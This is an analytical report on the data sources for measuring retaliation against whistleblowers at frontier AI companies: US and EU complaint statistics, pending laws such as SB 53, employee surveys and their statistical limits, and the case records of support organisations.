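The complaint that OpenAI whistleblowers made in July 2024 is presumably counted in the 2024 figure as one tip among tens of thousands, so readers can learn little about it from that figure. The complaint relied on an SEC rule against contracts that impede reports to the agency. Debevoise observes that the SEC has since put less emphasis on enforcing this rule. A drop in published cases under it would therefore not show that companies had rewritten their agreements.

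### No column for AI

Neither agency's published figures identify complaints about AI. OSHA's tables list cases by statute, with no breakdown by employer, industry or the subject of the original concern, so they do not distinguish a Sarbanes-Oxley case at an AI company from one at any other company.

The SEC sorts tips by subject, and the people who send them choose the category. The four most common in 2025 were manipulation (28%), offering fraud (27%), corporate disclosures and financials (11%) and cryptocurrencies (7%). AI is not among them. An employee who reported that her company was overstating what its model could do, known as AI washing, would probably pick offering fraud or corporate disclosures. In February 2025 the SEC set up a unit whose responsibilities include fraud involving AI, so its staff may well sort tips about AI internally, but the public can't see the result.

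This could change through new laws, which would produce different kinds of data.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's safety rules to the state attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to act. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The first annual report, which has yet to appear, should be the first official US count of whistleblower reports specifically about frontier AI.

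The attorney general's report will count disclosures of danger, but the law doesn't require it to count retaliation. An employee fired after reporting a risk would sue, and the report wouldn't have to include her lawsuit. The count of disclosures will also be partial, because it leaves out concerns that employees raise only with their employer. SB 53 requires the largest developers to run an anonymous internal channel and to share what comes in with their officers and directors at least every quarter. These companies will therefore have to know how many reports they receive, but they won't have to publish the number.

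Few people can use the whistleblower protections in California's AI law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments narrowed eligibility. An earlier draft covered contractors as well as employees, but the final version covers only employees whose job involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on a product team who discovers such a risk is not covered, though California's general whistleblower law may still protect her if the company has broken a rule.

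Because so few people are eligible, the first report may show only a few disclosures or none, and a count of zero would be as ambiguous as an absence of public cases. The attorney general also has to protect the people who report, which may limit any breakdown by company.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in the U.S. Senate in May 2025 with sponsors from both parties, would produce data on retaliation. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a breach of federal law related to AI, a security weakness that could let someone steal advanced AI technology, or a company's failure to respond to a "substantial and specific danger" to the public. The protection would cover reports to a regulator, the Justice Department, Congress or a superior at work.

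A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Secretary of Labor. If the Secretary made no final decision within 180 days, and the worker hadn't caused the delay in bad faith, she could sue her employer in federal court and ask for a jury. A worker who won would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. Because no contract could waive these rights, the employer couldn't force her into arbitration first.

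The bill borrows its burdens of proof from the law that protects airline whistleblowers. The worker has to show that her report contributed to the punishment. The employer then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. The workplace-safety law makes the worker prove that the report was the decisive reason, which is harder, so the same dismissals might yield more findings of retaliation under the bill.

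No clause requires anyone to publish statistics, but the Labor Department would probably add a line for AI to its tables, as it has done with other new statutes. In 2021, OSHA's tables first included the laws that protect people who report money laundering and criminal antitrust violations. In 2023 the agency docketed nine money-laundering cases and five antitrust cases, and none of the cases it closed under either law that year ended in a merit finding. The number of AI cases might be similarly small at first.

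The table would also cover far more than frontier companies. The bill applies to any employer engaged in commerce and defines AI broadly, excluding only common products with AI built in, such as word processors. A complaint from a hospital technician who lost her job after objecting to a diagnostic system would be counted on the same line as one from a researcher at Anthropic. Studying frontier companies would require a second breakdown by employer, which the department might refuse to provide because the numbers are so small.

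The bill has not passed. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential. Sayidali and colleagues thought this was the bill's best chance of a vote. In late September, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending on 5 November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). If Congress doesn't enact it before the session ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

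They would do so in a Congress with Democratic majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Three of the bill's six original Senate sponsors are Democrats, so the change of control won't necessarily hurt it, though Grassley will lose the committee chair he has used to promote it.

### Proposals to override state laws

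Congress could also reduce the available data. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*, it combines whistleblower protections with a three-year block on state laws about how companies develop AI models. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Trahan's office said the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized".

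It is unclear whether that would include SB 53's whistleblower provisions and the attorney general's annual report. If it did, California could publish its count only once, or never. The state's general whistleblower law looks safer, since it is a labour law that applies to every industry.

It is also uncertain what the federal government would count in return. The draft's whistleblower protections could lead to retaliation complaints that a federal agency would then tally. A related House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require developers to report safety incidents, whether or not any employee had raised the alarm. Incident counts would measure neither whistleblower reports nor retaliation, but in principle they could still help. If a company reported ten serious incidents in a year in which the state received no whistleblower reports about it, a researcher would have reason to ask why its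 staff had stayed silent.

Senate negotiators were discussing a separate measure in September. Part of it would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks, according to a lobbyist and a Senate aide cited in Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). President Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules for AI, so in the short term the most likely outcome may be that California's report goes ahead but there is no federal count.

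### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, applies the 2019 whistleblower directive to anyone who reports a breach of the Act. Since August 2026, these whistleblowers have had the directive's protection, including its rule on the burden of proof.

The directive also requires member states to send the European Commission annual statistics on the number of reports their authorities received, the number of resulting investigations and proceedings, and the outcomes. States include estimates of the financial damage and the money recovered where they have them. The duty applies only to figures that a country already holds centrally, so a government that leaves each regulator to keep its own records may have little to send.

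These are counts of reports. The "proceedings" are those that authorities start against the company because of what the whistleblower told them. If the company sacks her and she goes to a labour court, the required figures don't include her case. The directive also doesn't ask for a breakdown by subject, so in a national total a report about an AI model may be indistinguishable from reports about food safety and public contracts.

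Reports about frontier models may not reach the national totals. The Commission's AI Office supervises the companies that make general-purpose models, and in November 2025 it opened its own anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the Act. A Google DeepMind or OpenAI employee in Europe with a concern about a model would have good reason to use it. But the duty to supply statistics falls on member states, so unless the Commission publishes its own count, the European figures will omit the reports most relevant to frontier AI.

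## What surveys of employees can measure

Official complaint statistics cover people who say an employer punished them. Researchers can survey everyone on a staff list, including people who saw nothing wrong, people who kept quiet, and people who raised a concern and came to no harm. Surveys are the only evidence open to outsiders that can count both the people who raised concerns and those among them who suffered retaliation, the two figures needed to calculate a retaliation rate. Surveys also reach whistleblowers whose cases never become public. Griffith University's *World's largest whistleblowing project throws weight behind reforms* (2019) reports that fewer than 1% of whistleblowers in a large study in Australia and New Zealand went to the media.

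### US federal employees

The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from US federal staff and surveys them about their treatment at work. In 2010 it sent a questionnaire to 71,970 employees, whom it had sampled at random from the government's personnel records, and 58% replied. The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing the Whistle* (2011) describes how the questions narrowed the group:

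- 11% of respondents had personally seen, or had direct evidence of, illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year.
- Of the people who had seen something, 65% had told somebody.
- Of the people who had told somebody, 43% said others had identified them as the source.
- Of the people whom others had identified, 36% said they had experienced "some type of reprisal or threat of reprisal by management" in the past year.

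The final answer came from about 400 people out of more than 40,000 respondents. At the same rate, a company with 3,000 employees would have about 30 such people, even if every employee answered.

The board calculated the 36% from people whose identities became known. If it had used everyone who told somebody, the rate would have been about 15%, assuming that nobody punished a source they hadn't identified. But that group is too broad to be a good denominator, because it could include people who told only friends or relatives.

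The Merit Systems Protection Board's *Perceptions of Prohibited Personnel Practices* (2023) reports that, in the same 2010 survey, 8% of all staff with a view on the matter had seen or experienced retaliation against a whistleblower. The figure rose to 14% in 2016 and fell to 6.5% in 2021. It isn't a retaliation rate, since most people in the denominator had never reported anything, or a count of victims, since several colleagues can witness one incident. The proposed wording in the Board's *2021 Merit Principles Survey* asks whether an official in the respondent's work unit had punished or threatened "an employee" for a disclosure, whoever that employee was.

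Only 33% of the staff the board approached answered in 2021, down from 58% in 2010, and many were working from home because of the pandemic, with fewer chances to see how managers treated their colleagues. The drop from 14% to 6.5% may therefore be weak evidence that managers behaved better. The board also warns that its surveys record perceptions. Government Executive's *Feds Reported ‘Notable Levels’ of Perceived Banned Personnel Practices in 2021* (2023) quotes the board's newsletter on the data: "We cannot use it to state what actually happened."

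### Company employees around the world

The Ethics & Compliance Initiative, an American organisation that advises employers on ethics programmes, has surveyed company staff since 1994. Its *Global Business Ethics Survey* (2023) covered 75,495 employees in 42 countries, who answered through an online panel, a pool of people who have agreed to take surveys. In the median country, 65% had observed misconduct in the past year, 72% of those who observed it had reported it, and 46% of those who reported it felt they had suffered retaliation.

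Far more people reported seeing misconduct in this survey than in the federal one, and differences in the questions probably explain much of the gap. The federal board asked a single question about illegal or wasteful activity, while the Initiative asked about 26 specific types of misconduct. A long list prompts people to remember more incidents, including minor ones.

The Initiative's American figures have also changed too sharply to be reliable. Among US employees who reported misconduct, the share who perceived retaliation was 22% in 2013 and 44% in the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018). It then reached 71% in 2020 and fell to 53% in 2022. Retaliation itself probably did not triple in seven years and then fall that much in two. The Initiative says it has changed how it collects data as it hired different outside firms, which may explain some of the movement.

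A follow-up, the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Barriers to a Speak-Up Culture and the Risks of a Silent Workforce* (2024), compared workplaces by how strongly managers suppressed speaking up. Where suppression was low, 22% of the people who reported misconduct perceived retaliation, compared with 59% where it was high. Part of this difference is built into the measure, because supervisors' tolerance of retaliation counted as a sign of suppression. The comparison of reporting rates is more useful. In workplaces with a weak speak-up culture, 61% of people who saw misconduct reported it, compared with 82% in those with a strong one. If the same holds at AI companies, fear would also reduce the number of people there who report misconduct, which is the denominator of the retaliation rate.

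### Australia and New Zealand

Two rounds of an Australian project, Whistling While They Work, produced results that look contradictory. In 2006 and 2007 the researchers surveyed 23,000 public servants and received 7,663 responses. Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission (2007) announced that 22% of the whistleblowers among the respondents said managers or co-workers had treated them badly. For the second round, *Clean as a whistle* (Brown, 2019) reported answers from 17,778 people in 46 public and private organisations. Of the 5,055 who had raised a concern, 42% said managers or colleagues had treated them badly.

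The researchers nevertheless wrote in a newsletter of IBAC, the anti-corruption commission of the state of Victoria, that the share of public servants who suffered mistreatment had "changed little" over the decade. That makes sense only if the headline figures from the two rounds are not directly comparable.

In the second round, the researchers also asked managers and staff in roles such as audit and human resources about cases in which someone else had raised a concern, which most surveys don't do. These respondents said the whistleblower had been badly treated in 34% of those cases. These weren't necessarily the same cases that the whistleblowers described, so the figures can't show who was right about any one of them. But the 34% figure is still notable because managers have reason to play down mistreatment.

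Griffith University, which led the project, publicised a much higher figure, saying that more than 80% of whistleblowers faced negative repercussions for speaking up. That is the share who had at least one informal repercussion, and the list of these included stress from the suspected wrongdoing itself, which an employee can feel even if no one retaliates. About 49% had at least one formal repercussion, such as a poor appraisal or a less desirable posting, which is closer to what employment lawyers would call retaliation.

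The results also show that a survey can test employers' claims about themselves. All 36 organisations that answered a question about their procedures said they assessed the risk of harm to people who raised concerns, but only 8% of the people who had raised one knew of any such assessment. A high score for an AI company's whistleblowing policy could hide a similar gap if the score is based on the company's own answers.

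### Why the rates differ

The surveys produce rates from 8% to 82%:

| Survey | Who is in the denominator | What counts as harm | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | Staff whom others identified as the source of a report | Reprisal or threat by management | 36% |
| Merit Systems Protection Board, 2010 | All staff who had a view | Seeing or experiencing retaliation against a whistleblower | 8% |
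| Ethics & Compliance Initiative, US staff, 2022 | Staff who reported misconduct | Retaliation, as the employee perceived it | 53% |
| Queensland's Crime and Corruption Commission, 2006–07 | Public servants who blew the whistle | Bad treatment by managers or co-workers | 22% |
| Brown, 2017–18 | Staff who raised a concern | Bad treatment by managers or colleagues | 42% |
| Brown, 2017–18 | Staff who raised a concern | At least one informal repercussion, including stress | 82% |

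Most of the variation in the rates comes from the two middle columns. Counting coldness from colleagues as harm gives a higher rate than counting only what managers did, and dividing by all staff gives a lower rate than dividing by exposed whistleblowers.

The samples differ too. The federal board drew names from personnel records, the Initiative used people who sign up for surveys, and the 46 organisations in Brown's study were mostly already committed to whistleblowing. Brown says that sample is probably not representative. If employers who care about the subject treat whistleblowers better, the true Australian rate could be above 42%.

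These numbers can't simply be applied to AI companies, but Brown's analysis suggests that some features of AI work might raise the rate. The seniority of the people accused of wrongdoing was one of the strongest predictors of bad treatment by management. A researcher who objects to the launch of a model may be challenging a decision by the chief executive, who has far more power than a colleague whom an accountant reports for false expenses.

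### Surveys and interviews of AI staff

Nobody has published a survey of this kind for frontier AI companies. Coventry University's *AI Whistleblowers* (2026) describes original research in the area as "scarce". The closest attempt is an anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry, whose ethics board approved it. It is open to employees of six frontier companies and has a five-minute core section and an optional ten-minute extension. Employees on a work computer can scan a code to switch to a personal phone, so their employer's network doesn't record the visit.

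AIWI has no staff lists from the companies, so it has to judge from other signs whether a respondent really works at one of them. It says its recruitment routes give a first indication. It also looks for odd patterns in how people move through the form, asks trivial questions that only an insider could answer, and plans to remove contradictory responses at the end. Every question is optional, including the one about which company the respondent works for.

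AIWI's survey covers what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns, and which channels people use. AIWI's published list of topics doesn't include whether anyone suffered retaliation, so the results may describe obstacles to speaking up without showing how often retaliation happens. AIWI says it won't compare or rank companies. This removes one motive for employees to flatter or attack their employer, but it means readers won't learn whether one company treats whistleblowers worse than another. AIWI has promised a report, but no results appear to be public yet.

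AIWI's interviews with insiders suggest what a good questionnaire would need to ask about. One insider expected that using official channels would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another said it felt uncomfortable even to ask how the company's whistleblowing procedure worked. AIWI quoted these remarks individually without saying how many insiders shared the view, and they describe what people expect rather than what happened to them.

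Evidence from other industries makes the expectation plausible. Among federal employees who reported a reprisal or threat in 2010, 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them, and 9% said they had been fired. The Initiative found that exclusion was the form of retaliation employees perceived most often. A survey that asked AI staff only about dismissal and demotion would miss much of what they fear.

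*AI engineers know the ethical risks presented by AI* (University of Manchester, 2026) reports on interviews with engineers in technology, finance, semiconductor manufacturing and research. The engineers could readily name ethical problems in the systems they built, such as unfair automated decisions. Many also knew which safeguards they wanted but felt unable to introduce them. Alessia Vlasceanu, who led the study, said they worked in organisations where "raising concerns costs you professionally". Commercial deadlines and rewards for speed also held them back.

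Vlasceanu's findings help to explain why a concern might not lead to action, but in-depth interviews can't show how often retaliation occurs. The participants also worked for a much wider range of employers than the frontier AI companies. The team plans to test its findings with a larger survey of engineers. That survey could produce figures on retaliation if it includes questions about what happened to those who spoke up.

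### What sixty answers could show

In a hypothetical survey of sixty employees of frontier AI companies, twelve say they raised a concern in the past two years, and four of those twelve say they suffered retaliation.

The retaliation rate is 4 ÷ 12, or 33%. The 48 people who raised no concern help to establish how common it is to speak up, but they add nothing to the estimate of what happens afterwards. That estimate rests on twelve people, so chance could easily have moved it. Statisticians express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in about 95 of 100 repeated samples. A formula that works reasonably well for small groups, the Wilson interval, is:

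**(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

Here p is the observed rate (0.33), n is the number of people who raised a concern (12), and z is 1.96, the value for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 14% to 61%, so the survey would be consistent with a workplace where one whistleblower in seven suffers retaliation and with one where most do. To narrow the range to about 33% plus or minus ten percentage points, the researchers would need around 85 people who had raised a concern. If one employee in five raises a concern, the survey would need about 430 respondents.

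The interval accounts only for chance and assumes that the sixty respondents are a random sample of the workforce. They would not be, because employees choose whether to answer. If people who suffered retaliation are more or less likely to respond than others, the result has non-response bias.

The same sixty questionnaires are compatible with a retaliation rate of 20% or 50%, depending on how likely people who suffered retaliation were to answer. If they were twice as likely to answer as other whistleblowers, perhaps because they had a story to tell, a researcher would correct for this by counting each of the eight unharmed whistleblowers twice. That gives 4 harmed and 16 unharmed, a rate of 20%. If they were half as likely to answer, perhaps because they feared being recognised, the researcher would count each of the four harmed whistleblowers twice. That gives 8 harmed and 8 unharmed,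 a rate of 50%.

Surveying only current employees causes a similar problem because it misses people who have left. If half of those who suffered retaliation had already resigned or lost their jobs, and no other whistleblowers had left, the four who answered would represent eight, and the true rate would be 8 out of 16, again 50%. If harmed people were also twice as likely to answer as others, the two errors would cancel and the survey's 33% would be correct by chance.

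The federal board noticed this gap in its own survey. It said it was odd that any respondents reported being fired, because a person removed by an agency would be in the sample only if the agency had taken them back or they had found another federal job. The Initiative surveyed only people who had a job at the time, so it would have missed a whistleblower who was still unemployed.

Brown's study partly solved the problem by letting people describe a previous employer, and about a quarter of those who had raised a concern chose to. The same approach might suit frontier AI, because researchers often move between the few companies in the field. A former OpenAI employee now at Anthropic could report what happened at OpenAI. But people who left the industry altogether would still be missing, and they may include some of the worst cases. AIWI invites "any employee" of the six companies and doesn't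 mention former staff.

Researchers who start from a complete staff list can calculate how many people didn't answer, and sometimes investigate why. *Assessing Nonresponse Bias by Permitting Individuals to Opt Out of a Survey* (2020) describes an experiment in the US government's annual staff survey, whose response rate had been falling. The researchers gave some sampled employees an explicit chance to opt out, to learn more about why people don't respond. AIWI can't do this with people it has never contacted. If it recruits through open links or word of mouth, it won't know how many employees saw the invitation and ignored it.

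### Anonymity and verification in small teams

Employees who fear retaliation will want to stay anonymous, but researchers need some identifying information to confirm that respondents are real employees. AIWI has prioritized anonymity. Its survey doesn't record IP addresses or use cookies, so nothing obvious stops an outsider from posing as an employee or an employee from answering several times. In the invented example, one employee who filled in the form three times could account for three of the four reports of retaliation. The real figure would then be 2 out of 10, or 20%.

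AIWI's checks on navigation patterns and contradictory answers might catch this, but tracking navigation complicates its privacy promise. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" on its survey page, but also says there that it monitors metadata on how people complete the form. Both can be true if the software logs clicks without recording anything that identifies a device, but a nervous employee may not work that out.

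Researchers could apply a stricter check by requiring a company email address, but this would create a record linking a named person to the survey. A safer design would have a university confirm that someone is an employee and issue a single-use code, while a separate organisation collected the answers without learning who held which code. Employees would have to trust that the two never combined their records.

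No survey software can protect the anonymity of someone whose answers identify them. Federal inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside US agencies, described this problem with anonymous tips to the Merit Systems Protection Board. One wrote that the people under investigation could often use circumstantial evidence to work out who had reported them. Survey answers can identify people in the same way, especially on a very small safety team.

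The usual way to protect respondents' anonymity is to publish no figure for any group below a minimum size, such as ten people. Under that rule, a survey could publish nothing about a safety team as small as xAI's was in 2025. AIWI lets people skip the question about their employer, which protects them but prevents researchers from saying where the retaliation occurred. Combining all six companies would protect people better and give a larger sample, but a single average could hide the difference between a company that treats whistleblowers well and one that routinely punishes them.

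## How support organisations record cases

Support organisations are non-profits that give whistleblowers legal, technical, financial or psychological help. They hear from people who will never sue or talk to a reporter, and possibly from some who would ignore a survey. Their files probably hold better evidence of retaliation than any public source, but they publish very little of it.

### Who they are and what they do

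AIWI, which is also running the anonymous survey of frontier AI staff, is the only one of the main organisations that specialises in AI. In December 2024, when it was still called OAISIS, it launched Third Opinion, which it described as a service that lets AI professionals put questions to independent experts without sharing confidential information (OAISIS, 2024). AIWI refers people who need lawyers, counselling or money to the groups listed in its *Contact Hub*.

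Journalists, whistleblowers and lawyers founded The Signals Network in 2017. It mainly helps people who have given information to the press or are thinking of doing so. Its *How we support whistleblowers* lists legal advice, counselling, digital and physical security, grants and help finding a new job.

Jennifer Gibson, The Signals Network's former legal director, co-founded Psst in 2024. Psst's main tool is the Safe, an encrypted online deposit box that opened in January 2025. According to TIME, an insider can leave information there and either ask for a lawyer immediately or wait until someone else raises a similar concern. Psst prioritises people who work in technology or for the US government.

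Whistleblower Aid represents insiders in technology, government and national security. Its clients have included Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security. About half its cases are in technology, according to AIWI's profile *Whistleblower Aid*. The Government Accountability Project combines legal work with campaigning, and AIWI's directory credits it with defending more than 8,000 whistleblowers over 40 years. The National Whistleblower Center lobbies for stronger laws and, since January 2024, has run a programme that refers whistleblowers to lawyers. Thousands of whistleblowers seek representation through it each year, according to the center's *Information for Attorneys Considering Joining the ARP*.

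### From first message to case file

A hypothetical evaluator at a frontier AI company tests models before release. She notices that managers have stopped acting on her team's findings and complains to her director, who moves her to another project. She doesn't know whether the lapse is serious or whether the move was a punishment.

An employee who has been transferred could start with AIWI's *Third Opinion*. Using Tor, a browser that hides where a user is connecting from, she would ask a general question, such as what a company should do about failed safety tests before a release. AIWI staff would refine the question with her, find experts and relay their answers, which can take several weeks. AIWI promises to delete the conversation after 21 days of inactivity. Because she asked about testing, her transfer might never come up.

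If the experts shared her worry, she might apply to a group with lawyers, such as Government Accountability Project. Its *Online Intake Application* asks what she disclosed, to whom, and whether anyone else at work found out. It also asks whether she believes she has suffered retaliation, and lists types that include removal, gag orders, psychiatric examination and changes to duties. She can add dates, the managers involved, the employer's stated reason, and any sign that colleagues were treated more leniently for the same alleged offence. Her answers would address all four things that OSHA requires in a retaliation complaint. Records from the form would also cover people whom no whistleblower statute protects, which OSHA's case statistics do not.

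The group's lawyers may need a month to review the form. Some legal deadlines are as short as 30 days, and the form warns applicants to track deadlines themselves. An applicant who waited for a reply before filing a claim could lose the right to bring it, and would then be missing from the official figures.

The organisations then screen requests for help. The Government Accountability Project receives hundreds a year and chooses cases whose effects reach beyond the individual client. It turns away small-scale problems, but tells applicants that a refusal doesn't mean their case lacks merit. Psst similarly prefers to send workplace disputes and complaints about toxic managers to employment lawyers. The evaluator's chances would therefore depend more on the importance of the safety lapse than on how badly her director treated her. These groups are also unlikely to take on a junior employee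 whose company sacked him for reporting a minor problem, even though that is retaliation.

People whom the lawyers turn away may still get a referral. Government Accountability Project's *Referral Network & Co-Counsel Partnerships* describes a list of experienced whistleblower lawyers for applicants whose claims don't fit the organisation's criteria. According to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, Psst found an employment lawyer for Attaullah Baig, the former head of security at WhatsApp, who then sued Meta. His lawsuit is public, but when a referred client settles privately, the organisation that made the referral may never learn the outcome.

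Other groups would keep different records of the same evaluator. Whistleblower Aid's *SecureDrop* page also asks new contacts about retaliation, but the group deletes all messages 30 days after telling someone it won't take their case. Psst staff could read only the company's name and her area of work. They would open the rest if she asked for advice or, with her prior agreement, if a similar deposit arrived. For people seeking money from The Signals Network, AIWI's *The Signals Network Whistleblower Protection Fund (WPF)* recommends a first message with a short timeline, the help needed and the goal. That list doesn't include retaliation, though a timeline may well mention it.

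### Confidentiality and legal privilege

Attorney-client privilege protects what a client tells a lawyer to get legal advice, so a court can't normally force either of them to reveal it. At the Government Accountability Project, the protection starts when someone applies for help, before the lawyers have agreed to take the case. The group says it has defeated two federal subpoenas that would have made it name people who had confided in it. One case involved the Justice Department and the other Food Lion, a supermarket chain.

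AIWI has no such protection for its own conversations. Its directory warns people who ask for guidance not to describe their concern, because a court could later order AIWI to disclose what they said. The risk is plausible, since OpenAI has subpoenaed an advocacy group's lawyer for his messages with former employees. Third Opinion therefore asks for as little information as possible and soon deletes it, so the organisation most focused on AI has some of the thinnest records.

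Privilege covers communications, so it need not prevent a group from publishing totals that reveal nothing about any one client. Protect, a British charity that runs a free legal advice line for whistleblowers, publishes such totals. Its staff record how employers treated each caller, from thanking them to bullying or dismissing them, according to its *Advice Line Update*. In 2025, 71% of callers said they had faced victimisation, bullying or pressure to resign after raising concerns, according to Protect's *Impact Report 2025* (2026). New Law Journal (2025) reported a figure of 68% for the year before, when the charity worked on 3,336 cases.

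Protect's 71% almost certainly overstates the rate of retaliation, because people already in trouble are the most likely to call a legal advice line. Few callers resemble AI researchers. In 2024 about 30% worked in health and social care, and 51% earned less than £30,000. The figures do show that a charity can record retaliation consistently and publish the results without exposing anyone. Protect can do this partly because it has thousands of cases, whereas a published breakdown of nine cases could easily identify someone.

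### The Signals Network's 2025 figures

Nine is roughly the number of technology workers whom The Signals Network supported in 2025. The Signals Network's *Impact Report 2025* gives 556 requests for help, 79 people supported and one case that became public. The earlier figures come from The Signals Network's *289% increase in 2025!* (2025):

| Year | Requests | People supported | Supported as a share of requests |
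|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 102 | 45 | 44% |
| 2024 | 151 | 40 | 26% |
| 2025 | 556 | 79 | 14% |

The number of people The Signals Network supports depends heavily on its funding. It budgeted for revenue of $856,000 in the year to June 2026, and in April 2025 its fund for whistleblowers' expenses was nearly empty. It supported 56 people in the first half of 2025 but only 23 in the second half, although 307 more requests came in. With twice the money, it might have supported twice as many people even if employers had behaved no worse.

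Requests for help are also a poor guide to retaliation, because they can rise for other reasons. They rose again in 2026, when The Signals Network's *This is a wake up call* (2026) reported 220 in the first three months. The post attributes the rise partly to people witnessing more wrongdoing. Rastello's *Why requests from would-be whistleblowers are surging*, on the organisation's website, gives other explanations: whistleblowing is better known, more US government workers are getting in touch, and some people came because ChatGPT recommended The Signals Network. Dutch and Slovak public bodies have seen similar increases, which also points to causes beyond any one industry.

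The Signals Network's *2025 in focus*, the source for the figure of nine, divides the cases the organisation supported by sector: 26% government, 12% healthcare, 11% "tech and tech-AI" and 9% finance. If the percentages apply to the 79 people, 11% is 8.7, or about nine. But no whole number of people out of 79 gives 26%, since 20 would be 25% and 21 would be 27%. The Signals Network may have counted cases rather than people, or used a slightly different total.

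It is also unclear what the label covers. The Signals Network's newsletter *Whistleblowers & AI* (2026) gives the same 11% for "tech-AI". All nine may have worked on AI, or most may have worked for ordinary technology firms. The number from frontier AI companies could be anywhere from zero to nine.

The one public case concerned Victoria Flores, a former commander at the sheriff's office in Riverside County, California. In July 2025 she sued the sheriff and other officials, alleging that they had retaliated after she raised concerns about deaths and the use of force in custody. So none of the nine technology clients came forward publicly, though any of them could have been an anonymous source for a published story.

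It is not known how many of the nine suffered retaliation. The Signals Network defines a whistleblower as anyone who has publicly disclosed, or is considering disclosing, a work-related threat to the public interest. A client may therefore have told nobody at her company, which would then have had nothing to retaliate against. According to the impact report, some people who contacted the organisation had faced retaliation and others feared surveillance or legal consequences, but the report gives no number for either group.

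Comparing years is also risky. AIWI's *The Signals Network*, a profile apparently based on 2024 figures, puts a third of about 40 cases in technology, or roughly 13 people. If that is right, the number of technology clients fell in a year when the total nearly doubled. Technology workers may have been speaking up less, or some may have gone to Psst, which received about 100 requests in its first year, including 55 deposits in the Safe. Psst also takes government workers, and GIJN's report doesn't break the requests down by sector.

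### AIWI's case library

AIWI has collected only cases that had already become public. It found more than 70 and has so far published the 22 that bear most directly on AI safety or frontier companies. AIWI's *Case Studies* lists news articles, company documents and government records as its sources. AIWI invited the named whistleblowers to review their entries, but not all replied. It did not contact the companies, so the entries give their side only where it was already on record.

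The library's main finding is that all six named cases had an impact on the company. This result was almost inevitable, because AIWI counts increased public scrutiny as an impact and any case that appears in news articles has attracted some.

A stricter test would ask whether the company changed something. Four of the six entries describe such a change:

- Tesla recalled two million vehicles after Lukasz Krupski's reports.
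- Google dropped the censored search engine for China that Jack Poulson had opposed.
- Google reorganised its work on AI ethics after Timnit Gebru's departure.
- Microsoft altered an image generator that Shane Jones had found producing violent and sexual images.

Daniel Kokotajlo's case would be a fifth, since OpenAI rewrote its exit agreements. Frances Haugen's entry lists new European and British laws but no change at Meta. Five out of six is still high, though it is unclear how much each whistleblower contributed to the change. According to the library, Kokotajlo's case significantly influenced California's SB 53, but AIWI wrote in its launch post that any direct link between his case and new policy was unknown.

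AIWI also concludes that individual outcomes vary and "are not universally negative". Of the six people, three founded organisations, one is still at the company they criticised, and Krupski is out of work. AIWI's summary doesn't say what became of the sixth. The conclusion is fair, since even one good outcome would support it, but these descriptions leave out a lot. Krupski's two court victories brought him about £10,000, and someone may found an organisation by choice or because it is the best option left when their old industry won't hire them.

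The library has no retaliation field, so an employee can't use one to judge her own chances of being punished. According to AIWI's short summaries, Krupski faced sanctions and Google pushed Gebru out. Kokotajlo's case counts as retaliation only if a threat to take someone's shares does. The summaries mention no punishment of the other three, but it may still have happened. A reader could therefore put the retaliation rate at 33% or 50%, but only for six people whom the press had already noticed.

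The 16 anonymous cases are even less useful for studying retaliation, because a reader can't find out what happened to an unnamed source. Many of them also don't correspond to a single person. AIWI records one case for the more than 30 current and former xAI workers who reported that the company's chatbot, Grok, had produced child sexual abuse material. Another entry concerns a leaked Meta document. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 cases and xAI for five, which could reflect worse conduct, staff who are more willing to leak, or closer press coverage of those companies.

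### What would make the records comparable

To combine these records, the organisations would first have to agree on who and what to count. The Signals Network includes people who are only thinking of speaking publicly, while the Government Accountability Project defines a whistleblower as someone who chooses to disclose evidence. The xAI workers would count as one case in AIWI's library, but as more than 30 people in The Signals Network's figures if it had supported them all. Counting people would work better for a retaliation rate, because the outcome could differ for each worker.

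Every organisation would also need the same retaliation field, kept separate from a field for whether the person had raised a concern. Suppose four of nine technology clients had only asked for advice, and three of the five who had raised a concern had suffered retaliation. The retaliation rate would be 60% among those five, but 33% among all nine clients. The Government Accountability Project's form already separates people who have reported wrongdoing from those who have not. Staff would need to update the record later, perhaps after a year, because an employer may not retaliate until after the first call.

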